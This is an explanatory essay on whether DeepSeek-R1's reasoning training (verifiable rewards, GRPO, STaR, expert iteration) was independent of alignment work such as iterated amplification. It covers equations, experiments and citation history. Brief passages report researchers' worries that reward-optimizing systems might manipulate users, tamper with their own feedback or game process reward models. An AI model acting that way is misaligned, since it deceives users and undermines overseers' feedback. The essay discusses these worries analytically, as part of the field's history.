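# DeepSeek-R1 and the question of whether reasoning training was invented independently of alignment research

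## The question, and what iterated amplification proposed

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, along with a paper on how its engineers had trained it to reason. The central idea was to give a model problems in mathematics and programming, let it write out its working at any length, and reward it when the final answer was correct. Years earlier, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, had worked on iterated amplification, another way to take models beyond what people can demonstrate. People disagree about whether DeepSeek's method needed or took anything from that work, and the answer depends on what each method consists of.

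A language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. It can continue a page of prose, but it has had no training yet in following instructions or working through problems. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that has learned what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that compares the answer with a known one or runs tests on code. If the question is 17 times 24, the program gives one point for 408 and zero for any other number, regardless of the working. This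 is an outcome reward because it depends only on the end result, whereas a process reward scores each step of the working. A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

*What just happened?*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, gives one reason to suspect a link between reasoning training and alignment research. It contends that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities over the past decade, chiefly by scaling up language models and developing RLHF. On that view, reasoning models could be another example. But the retrospective also holds that the engineering these researchers did diverged from amplification theory almost at once. It is an insider's recollection, sharply critical of the big Western labs, and it covers OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic rather than DeepSeek.

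### Tasks that nobody can score

Iterated amplification addresses the problem of where a training signal comes from. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of that signal. For a game of Go, a program can determine who won. For labeling photographs or driving a car well, a person can show the right behavior or judge it. For tasks "beyond human scale," such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, one person can neither do the job nor reliably judge the result. Waiting to see how a transit system turns out would delay every data point by ten years.

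The usual fallback is to train on a convenient proxy for the real goal. Christiano and his coauthors worried about what happens when a powerful learner strongly optimizes such a proxy. For instance, a system that maximizes the satisfaction users report might manipulate those users. The researchers wanted to build a training signal for the hard task out of easier tasks that people can handle.

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) illustrates the operation that iterated amplification is built from with an example. Suppose a person asks a weak question-answering system whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and it replies, "I don't know." With a little time, the person can still use the system to find the answer by asking how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a liter of water (360 grams), and then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person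 concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together, the person and the system have answered a question that the system could not answer alone.

Working this way is slow, so the proposal adds a second operation, distillation, in which engineers train a model to imitate the combined system's answers directly. The whole loop runs as follows:

1. A human overseer receives a question that is too hard for the current model.
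2. The overseer splits it into subquestions.
3. Copies of the model answer the subquestions.
4. The overseer combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
5. Engineers train the model to go straight from the original question to that answer.
6. The improved model becomes the overseer's new assistant, and the loop starts again with harder questions.

Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), reduces this to one line of pseudocode, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where H is the human and A the model. The human stays the same while the model improves. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version of the scheme the same way, as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model. Each distillation loses something, because the new model only approximates the slower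 team of human and model that it imitates. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the process as two steps forward and one step back.

Christiano's favorite comparison was with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced on October 18, 2017. His essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) appeared the next day. AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests moves. A search of 1,600 steps uses those suggestions to find a better move, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. As the network improves, the search improves too. Iterated amplification has the same structure, but with a person consulting copies of a model in place of the search.

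AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification differ in the role they give people. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) presents its program as part of a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance with no human input. Go allows this because each game ends with a winner. Christiano deliberately kept a person in the loop. His method had no equivalent measure of success, so the goal existed only in the person's choices about what to ask and how to weigh the replies.

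In the AlphaGo Zero essay, Christiano suggested that a model might "think longer" about an issue by repeatedly updating a kind of mental workspace. This seems to anticipate chain of thought, but training in his loop teaches the model to skip the long deliberation and jump to the conclusion, whereas a reasoning model learns to write the deliberation out every time.

### One sum, two rounds

For example, an overseer might be able to add only two numbers at a time, and a model might have already learned to do the same by copying the overseer. Neither could then compute 3 + 5 + 2 + 7 + 4 + 1 + 6 + 8 in a single step.

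In the first round, the overseer works out sums of four numbers. For 3 + 5 + 2 + 7, the overseer asks one copy of the model for 3 + 5 and another for 2 + 7, gets back 8 and 9, and adds them to get 17. After many such sums, the engineers train the model on the questions and final answers, without the subquestions. The model can now add four numbers in one step.

In the second round, the overseer splits the full sum in half. The improved model returns 17 for the first four numbers and 19 for the last four. The overseer adds these to get 36, and the engineers train the model on sums of eight. The overseer has never done anything harder than add two numbers, but the length of the sums the model can do has doubled twice. After ten rounds, it could add 2,048 numbers. Without distillation, the overseer and a staff of assistants would have to do 2,047 separate additions for every such question.

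Nobody in this example has the correct answers to check against. If one copy of the model replies 18 instead of 17 in the second round, the overseer arrives at 37, and the model learns that wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their experiments. The combined system was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the model alone was on questions one level shallower, because each deeper answer depended on several shallower ones being right.

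With a verifiable reward, no overseer chooses how to split the same sum. A program stores the correct answer, 36. The model writes whatever working it likes and scores one point for 36 and zero otherwise, and the training algorithm favors whatever led to the point. Christiano and his coauthors described this possibility more than six years before R1. In an appendix on the transit example, they noted that with an external, ground-truth measure of quality, no human would need to propose a decomposition, and an AI could search for whatever worked best. But they were interested in problems whose answers couldn't be checked this way.

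### What the 2018 experiments tested

The 2018 paper tested the loop on five toy problems with known solutions. In one, the model receives a shuffle of 64 items and must work out where a given item lands after up to 63 repetitions of that shuffle. The natural way to split the question is in half, so that 40 repetitions become 20 followed by 20 more. Another problem is to find the shortest route between two points in a network.

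A hand-written algorithm, instead of a person, served as the overseer and supplied the subquestions. A second model learned to predict the algorithm's outputs so that the researchers could query the algorithm less often. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while ordinary supervised learning from the correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as supervised learning but used roughly twice the computation per question.

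The experiments showed that training can remain stable when a model learns from changing targets built partly from its own answers. The model can still learn the correct answers without an outside reward. But the paper explicitly said that the experiments shed no light on whether people can break up interesting real-world problems. The networks were also small and trained from scratch on symbols, so the results provide little evidence about getting a pretrained language model to reason.

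### A checklist of ingredients

Four ingredients stand out from the proposal, and each gives something definite to look for in DeepSeek's method and its relatives.

| Ingredient | Its role in amplification | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Human overseer | Directs the work and supplies the goal | RLHF uses people too, but to judge answers |
| Explicit task decomposition | The overseer chooses the subquestions | Ordinary algorithms, from sorting to route-finding |
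| Supervision of steps | The overseer's intermediate decisions become training data, or the overseer inspects the model's reasoning | Process rewards |
| Learning from an amplified version of itself | The model imitates the overseer working with copies of the model | AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration |

Hardly anything in the right-hand column is unique to alignment research. Engineers were splitting problems into parts long before anyone worried about superintelligence. The self-improving loop is also used elsewhere. Christiano and his coauthors described their method as very similar to expert iteration, in which search finds better answers than the model usually gives and the model then learns from them. They said the key difference was that amplification has no external objective. A self-improving loop in DeepSeek's training would therefore be weak evidence that DeepSeek drew on Christiano's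 work.

In amplification, a person decides how to split the task, copies of the model do the parts, and the person's way of putting the parts together defines what counts as a good answer. This combination is peculiar to amplification. A model that breaks a problem into pieces in its own chain of thought, because doing so happened to earn reward, has not used amplification's decomposition, since no person decided how to split the problem.

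Versions of iterated amplification differ in how they supervise intermediate steps. In the 2018 experiments, the main model learned only from questions and final answers, and only the stand-in for the overseer learned from intermediate decisions. Zhu's FAQ describes a fuller version of the agenda, in which the model must also explain how it reached its actions. The overseer, helped by other copies of the model, audits those explanations at random and punishes anything suspicious. Zhu wrote that imitation alone leaves out components that the safety case depends on. So a method could closely match the simple loop and still lack most of what made amplification an alignment proposal.

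The use of reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish the two methods either. Christiano and his coauthors used imitation in their experiments, but they expected that many important applications would instead derive a reward from the overseer's team and train the model to maximize it. Training with a reward is amplification if the reward comes from a person working with copies of the model, but not if it comes from an answer key.

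### What people expected before 2022

It is hard to find a clear prediction, published before 2022, that work on amplification would speed up AI capabilities. One may well exist, since much of the debate took place in comment threads, private documents and conversation. The best-known published arguments are mostly about the opposite worry, that amplification would be too weak or too slow to keep up with less careful methods.

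Proponents of iterated amplification expected it to make models more capable, and counted that as a benefit. In October 2018, Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting training signals on harder tasks. The first was that machine learning systems could then do new things, and the second was safety. In July 2018, Alex Mennen argued in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that the amplification stage should raise both capability, through extra computing power, and alignment, through the human overseer. Both claims are about the loop's effect on a model, not the pace of the field.

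Christiano's stated goal, in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, was to make aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI. Cotra thought it reasonable to expect a finished amplification model to cost no more to run than a rival, but left open whether training it would be affordable. Christiano had judged capability amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined, and an unlikely choice for machine learning researchers interested in alignment, which suggests he did not expect it to drive AI progress.

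In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (March 2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that the scheme would reach high capability. He imagined a bureaucracy of assistants who each exist for one day and can just about learn algebra by evening, and asked how they would invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano replied that this was an empirical disagreement about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and proposed finding simple tasks to test it on. Two years later, when asked about promised demonstrations, he said progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

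In the same essay, Yudkowsky came close to describing a verifiable reward. To get a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, you can run each candidate, check whether it solves cubes, and train on the score. He worried that the check can't rule out a program that also does something harmful. A team that didn't mind that risk could plug in the checker "and let rip," while a careful team would have new basic problems to solve. He thought such problems could plausibly add two years to a safe project. He wasn't writing about language models, but he assumed that anyone could train against a checker without amplification.

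One commenter under Christiano's AlphaGo Zero essay estimated how long a narrowly defined, aligned amplification system would take to build, compared with the time OpenAI would need to build an unrestricted general AI. The commenter gave a 0.1 percent chance that it would take no longer, 5 percent that it would take at most twice as long, and 30 percent that it would take at most ten times as long. This is one person's guess under a strict definition, but it reflects the wider discussion. People argued over how large a penalty amplification would carry and rarely raised the idea that it might give everyone else a shortcut.

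### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that reasoning training was invented "independently" of alignment research may mean that the method works without amplification's components, that its inventors did not get it from alignment research, or that somebody else would have found it soon anyway. Only the second claim is about independence, since the first is about whether those components are necessary and the third is about whether the invention was inevitable.

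A bakery example shows why these questions are separate. Suppose a baker starts selling a good cake made without eggs, some years after a rival published a recipe that relies on them. Tasting the cake shows that eggs aren't necessary, but not where the recipe came from, because the baker may have started with the rival's recipe and removed the eggs. If her notebooks show that she had never heard of the rival, her recipe is independent, and it would be even if it used eggs. Neither the cake nor the notebooks can settle whether another baker would have made an eggless cake by the following spring. That would require evidence about what other bakers were doing at the time.

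The same goes for R1. To find out whether the overseer and the subquestions are dispensable, you look at the training recipe and at what happens when other teams run it. Independence is a historical question, and the evidence is citations, dates, and who had read or worked with whom. A missing citation is some evidence of independence, but people also absorb ideas without citing them and cite work out of courtesy. Inevitability is the hardest to establish because it concerns a world in which DeepSeek never published. Other teams reaching the same method at about the same time would be good evidence, as it is in studies of multiple discovery, but only if those teams weren't copying DeepSeek or working from a common source. A lab that reproduces R1 a month after reading the paper has shown that the recipe works, but not that the lab would have thought of it.

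## 2017 to August 2024: training on checked answers before the first reasoning models

By the end of August 2024, before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, researchers had published most of the parts of R1's training method. These included a loop in which a system learns from its own best attempts, a version of that loop for written reasoning, and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Researchers had also done a training run in which GRPO's reward came from a program that checks the model's work. The loop came from research on board games, while much of the reinforcement learning machinery came through RLHF, which alignment researchers had helped to develop.

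### A loop from board games

Imitation learning trains a network to copy a stronger player, so the network usually ends up no better than that player. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) proposed a method they called expert iteration to get past this limit. A slow search is the "expert", and a fast neural network is the "apprentice". The apprentice learns to predict the expert's moves, then guides the expert's next search. AlphaGo Zero uses the same kind of loop.

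The researchers tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A network trained to copy a search of 10,000 simulated games per move played about as well as the search itself, winning 87 of 162 games. Putting the network back into the search helped more. The combination beat the plain search 97 percent of the time, whereas doubling the number of simulated games won only 56 percent. The final system, which started with no knowledge of strategy, defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

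DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero five months later. Neither project was about alignment. Anthony and colleagues wanted better planning and took their analogy from the psychology of fast intuition and slow deliberation.

Using the loop on word problems requires substitutes for the search and the rules of the game. A language model can sample several attempts at a problem instead of searching a board, and each attempt can be checked against a stored answer instead of being scored by the rules.

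### STaR and the 0/1 reward

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) made both substitutions and named expert iteration as an inspiration. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For one set of about 9,700 questions, they showed it ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each question. They kept the attempts that ended in the right answer, without checking the reasoning. They then trained the original model on those attempts and used the improved model to produce the next batch.

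On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5 percent, 12.5 percentage points above the same model trained to answer directly. A directly trained model 30 times larger scored 73.0 percent. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, the model reached 89.5 percent after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained on answers without working.

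Copying your own correct answers looks like ordinary supervised learning, but Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates reinforcement learning. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes a particular output y, including both the working and the answer. Let R(y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's average reward, which here is just its success rate, is

J = Σ p(y) R(y)

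where the sum runs over all possible outputs. To improve the model, you follow the gradient ∇J, the direction in which changing the parameters raises J fastest. Because ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), the gradient is

∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y)

This is an average over the model's own outputs, so you can estimate it by sampling. Each wrong sample contributes zero because R(y) is zero. Each right sample contributes ∇log p(y), which is the adjustment supervised learning would make to imitate that sample. So a small training step on the correct samples is a step of reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward, up to a scaling factor.

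For example, suppose a model works carefully on 30 percent of its attempts and guesses on the other 70 percent. Careful work gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and guessing 10 percent, so the model is right on 25 percent of attempts. Of every 100 attempts, the filter keeps 18 careful ones and 7 guesses. If the model learns to imitate this mixture perfectly, it will work carefully 72 percent of the time, and its success rate will rise to 46 percent. After another round, it will work carefully 94 percent of the time and succeed on 57 percent of attempts, even though nobody has told it that careful work is better.

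STaR departs from the exact gradient by generating each attempt from the most probable text instead of sampling at random, and by taking many training steps on the same batch. The basic loop also cannot learn from a problem that the model always fails, so it eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to that answer, and training on the reasoning with the hint removed.

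### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

In the example, 7 of the 25 attempts that the filter keeps are lucky guesses, and the model learns to imitate those too. An outcome reward gives lucky guesses the same score as sound reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much this matters in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022).

They worked with a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Their purest outcome method was STaR's loop, which they credited to the expert iteration papers on Hex and Go. Their simplest process method was imitating complete solutions written by people. They also trained reward models, which are networks that score solutions, on two kinds of labels. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, and a process reward model learns from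 people's judgments of each step.

The researchers reported two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems a model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which the working contains a mistake. The model attempted each problem 96 times, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected the answer.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
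|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, no training | Majority vote | 41.5% | not measured |
| STaR's loop | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| STaR's loop | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then expert iteration with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
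| Imitation, then expert iteration with a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding the model for correct final answers taught it to get answers right about as well as training it to imitate people's steps, and it needed far less labeling. A final answer takes one to four tokens (short pieces of text), while a full solution takes hundreds. But the model trained on final answers more often reached the right answer through faulty working. It once wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the right total.

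The trace error rates are rough estimates, since they come from human judgments of 200 solutions per model. The 19.8 percent figure falls to 7.9 percent if you count only mistakes that both raters saw, and rises to 31.7 percent if you count mistakes that at least one rater saw.

More surprisingly, the outcome reward model had learned only from final answers, but its scores agreed with people's step-by-step judgments 85 percent of the time and with its own training labels only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a bad step is easier for a network than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome-only system with this model's scores instead of checking answers directly, trace error fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. They warned that mathematics may be unusual because bad reasoning there rarely leads to a right answer.

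Safety was one of their motives. They worried that a system rewarded only for results might manipulate people or tamper with its own feedback. Process rewards would help only if people could understand the steps they were judging. The researchers suggested that methods such as amplification could help people understand the steps in hard tasks. The outcome method didn't use amplification.

### OpenAI's case for process rewards

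Six months later, OpenAI reported a much larger experiment that seemed to favor process rewards. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection taken from mathematics competitions. A version of GPT-4 generated the solutions. The researchers mostly chose ones that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since these exposed the reward model's mistakes.

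They then tested how well each reward model could pick a correct solution from up to 1,860 attempts per problem. The process reward model did so for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, while the outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the process reward model scored 72.9 percent, the outcome reward model 63.8 percent and the majority vote 61.3 percent.

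These two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the difference in their results couldn't be attributed to the type of label alone. The researchers ran a smaller comparison in which the large process reward model replaced the human labelers and every small reward model was trained on the same solutions. The small models trained on process labels did better at every amount of data. Part of their advantage over models trained with automatic answer checking came from solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer marks as correct.

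Lightman and colleagues thought the amount of data explained the apparent conflict with DeepMind's result. In their experiments, a small number of process labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and a larger number of process labels worked better. DeepMind had collected process labels for only 1,560 solutions.

OpenAI presented the work as good news for alignment. Safer methods sometimes make a system perform worse, and this loss is known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, because it rewarded reasoning that people endorsed and also helped the system solve more problems. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI wrote that the method might offer "the best of both worlds" if the result carried over to other subjects.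 But the experiments measured only how many problems the system solved, so the safety claim rested on an argument about what people can see and approve.

In 2023, it was reasonable to expect the next advance in reasoning to come from rewarding individual steps in a solution. The technology news site The Decoder suggested that the work by Lightman and colleagues could determine OpenAI's future direction. But the evidence was incomplete, because the researchers had deliberately not used reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Their reward model only picked from a fixed set of solutions, so the model that wrote them couldn't adapt to its weaknesses. A model trained against such scores for thousands of training steps tends to drift toward whatever the reward model overrates.

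DeepMind's researchers had tried training with both kinds of reward model and found almost no difference in final-answer error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later listed process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. By 2026, researchers commonly treated relying on process reward models as a known hazard. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using them as the main training signal, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that they bring back the opportunity for gaming that automatic answer checks had removed.

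### From PPO to GRPO

STaR throws away wrong answers, but a reinforcement learning algorithm can also learn from them by making them less likely. The standard algorithm for language models was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a general method, with simulated control problems among its tests. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, started from PPO and removed one of its most expensive parts. In their notation, slightly simplified, PPO trains a language model to maximize

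J_PPO(θ) = E [ (1/|o|) Σₜ min( ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, o is an output of |o| tokens, and E is an average over questions and sampled outputs. The ratio ρₜ is the current model's probability of token t, given the question and the preceding text, divided by the probability under the slightly older version that generated the output. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the result was than expected.

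The clip keeps any one update from going too far. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it. Raising that probability to 0.60, where ρₜ reaches 1.2, increases the training objective, but raising it further does not. For a token with the same starting probability and a negative advantage, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.40.

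To measure whether a result was better than expected, PPO uses a value model, a second network that reads an unfinished output and predicts the reward to come. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Predicting the reward is also hard because it typically arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning makes prediction even harder, since a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the beginning.

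Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) dispenses with the value model. For each question, the language model writes a group of G answers, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. The objective becomes

J_GRPO(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢₜ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢₜ ) − β Dᵢₜ } ]

where i numbers the answers in the group. With an outcome reward, every token in answer i gets the same advantage:

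Aᵢₜ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

In words, you take the answer's reward, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.

The last term in the objective, β Dᵢₜ, penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. If x is the reference copy's probability for a token divided by the current model's probability, then Dᵢₜ = x − log x − 1. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. On average, it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PPO for language models usually includes a similar penalty in the reward, but GRPO subtracts it separately, which keeps the advantage simple to calculate.

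### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to one question, and a program gives 1 point to each of the 4 right answers and 0 to each of the 12 wrong ones. The average reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are

- for each right answer, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- for each wrong answer, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training raises the probability of every token in the 4 right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the 12 wrong ones. The total weights on the two groups are equal, since 4 × 1.73 and 12 × 0.58 differ only by rounding. STaR would have trained only on the right answers. Neither method identifies which steps mattered. If a right answer contains a pointless detour, GRPO makes the detour more likely too. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one mistake, GRPO makes all ten less likely. The hope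 is that over many questions, good steps turn up more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so the average and standard deviation are also 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. Programmers avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, which makes every advantage 0. The model then learns nothing from the question, and only the penalty for moving away from the reference copy remains. The same happens if all 16 answers are right.

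| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to discourage |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, but only if the model produces one. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, all 16 answers in a group will be wrong about 85 percent of the time. GRPO therefore depends on questions of the right difficulty and on a model that can already solve some of them. DAPO, a later variant that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

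GRPO reduced the computing resources needed for training, but it doesn't seem to have added a capability that PPO lacked. DeepSeek's engineers compared the two on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but nearly caught up after they carefully tuned that setting, though it still needed the extra network.

### What DeepSeekMath tested

Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions. They used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH and sampled 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each question. The model's score rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH.

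In these experiments, a program checked final answers, and its verdicts became the training labels for a reward model. GRPO then used the reward model's scores as the reward, rather than the verdicts themselves. The method in the paper that introduced GRPO was therefore close to RLVR, but was not RLVR.

The researchers also compared outcome and process supervision. In process supervision, a reward model scored each step, and the researchers normalized the scores across the group. A token's advantage was the sum of the scores for the current step and all later ones, so a late mistake didn't necessarily count as heavily against a good beginning. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, process supervision did better than outcome supervision, and both beat a version of STaR's loop that kept sampling from the latest model. DeepSeek's evidence in February 2024 therefore favored rewarding steps,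 and Shao and colleagues named better process reward models as a direction for future work.

DeepSeekMath described all these methods with one formula. Each method assigns a coefficient to every token in a set of outputs, then adjusts the model to make each token more likely in proportion to its coefficient. Imitating human solutions uses a coefficient of 1 for every token. Keeping only correct samples, as STaR does, uses 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO uses the advantage, with a correction for the KL penalty. The paper therefore placed STaR and GRPO in the same family, and it called all of the methods either direct or simplified forms of reinforcement learning.

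After reinforcement learning, a majority vote among many of the model's answers was right more often, but the chance that at least one of the answers was right did not improve. Shao and colleagues concluded that the training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not improved its fundamental abilities.

### A reward from a proof checker

The direct check came in August 2024 with *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, in which Xin, Ren and colleagues trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compared 32 attempted proofs of each theorem. The researchers selected about 4,500 theorems that the model could prove on some attempts but not others, because a group of attempts with identical scores would give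 it nothing to learn from.

This was reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward in the full sense, and in one of its two modes the model also wrote out its reasoning, planning the proof in ordinary language inside code comments. The project also used expert iteration to build the data for an earlier, supervised stage, so a single DeepSeek system now combined parts of the method that had first appeared separately.

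A model can match the answer key on a word problem through bad reasoning, but the proof checker Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. Rewarding only the finished proof therefore still rules out lucky guesses of the kind that DeepMind's researchers had found.

The reinforcement learning stage brought modest gains. With 128 attempts per theorem and the written plans switched on, success rose from 50.4 to 51.6 percent on miniF2F, a set of high-school and competition problems, and from 15.9 to 18.2 percent on ProofNet, which is based on undergraduate textbooks. Xin and colleagues interpreted the gains as a real improvement in ability because, unlike in DeepSeekMath, they persisted as the number of attempts grew. The ProofNet result supports this interpretation better than the miniF2F result, because the 1.2-point gain on miniF2F is not much larger than the reported variation between runs.

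Junxiao Song and Zhihong Shao co-wrote both the DeepSeekMath and the Prover papers, and *DeepSeek-R1* names them among its core contributors. It also credits Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics.

### The debt to RLHF

DeepSeek's method drew on more than game-playing research and STaR, which complicates the case that it was independent of alignment research. GRPO is a modification of PPO as engineers used it in RLHF, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged this. The background section of the R1 paper describes the usual training of language models as supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning. It cites the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences by Paul Christiano and colleagues, and the 2022 paper on InstructGPT by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, which used RLHF to make a language model follow instructions. It then presents GRPO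 as a replacement for PPO in that kind of training that is simpler and uses less computation.

DeepSeekMath cited the InstructGPT paper for the use of PPO on language models and for the penalty that keeps a model near its reference copy. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) calls GRPO "an RLHF method." This description is loose, because GRPO needs no human feedback when a program supplies the reward, but it reflects where the algorithm came from.

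The connection to alignment research also involves individual researchers, some of whom developed both amplification and techniques that DeepSeek acknowledged using. Two of the three people who wrote the 2018 amplification paper, Christiano and Dario Amodei, also co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper too, and he and Christiano both worked on InstructGPT. Leike and Schulman later worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

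It is harder to say how much DeepSeek's work depended on RLHF. PPO came from general reinforcement learning, and learning from checked answers has a separate history in expert iteration and STaR. RLHF contributed a working method for language models, which was to score a complete output, update the model with PPO, and keep it close to a reference copy. Another team might have managed without this method, since STaR had shown that ordinary training on correct samples could produce some improvement, but DeepSeek's researchers started from the RLHF version.

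Shao and colleagues also read more recent alignment work. They noted that about 20 percent of the step labels in OpenAI's dataset were wrong, and wanted algorithms that could cope with such errors. For this they looked to weak-to-strong generalization, a 2023 OpenAI project on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, and predicted that such alignment methods would bring "a fundamental change" to learning algorithms. They didn't cite the 2018 amplification paper, and GRPO doesn't need an overseer who splits up questions. Judging by the record up to August 2024, the method owed something to alignment research but may have taken nothing from amplification.

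## September 2024 to January 2025: OpenAI's o1 and the projects that followed

By the end of August 2024, researchers could read how to train a language model on checked answers, but the modest gains DeepSeek had published gave them little reason to invest heavily in the method. On September 12, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, and reported far larger gains. Over the next four months, DeepSeek and at least three other groups released work of the same kind. Whether DeepSeek's method was independent depends partly on what these groups could have learned from OpenAI.

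### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) opened with test scores. Given one attempt at each problem on AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent. An early version of the new model, o1-preview, solved 44.6 percent, and the full o1 solved 74.4 percent.

OpenAI attributed o1's performance to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Two charts showed o1's AIME accuracy rising, one with more reinforcement learning and the other with more time spent thinking about each problem. Both charts plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power again.

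OpenAI also said the model had learned to correct its own mistakes, switch approaches when one wasn't working, and break hard steps into simpler ones. Breaking up hard steps resembles the decomposition in iterated amplification, but OpenAI didn't mention an overseer who chose the pieces. The company published several of o1-preview's chains of thought as samples.

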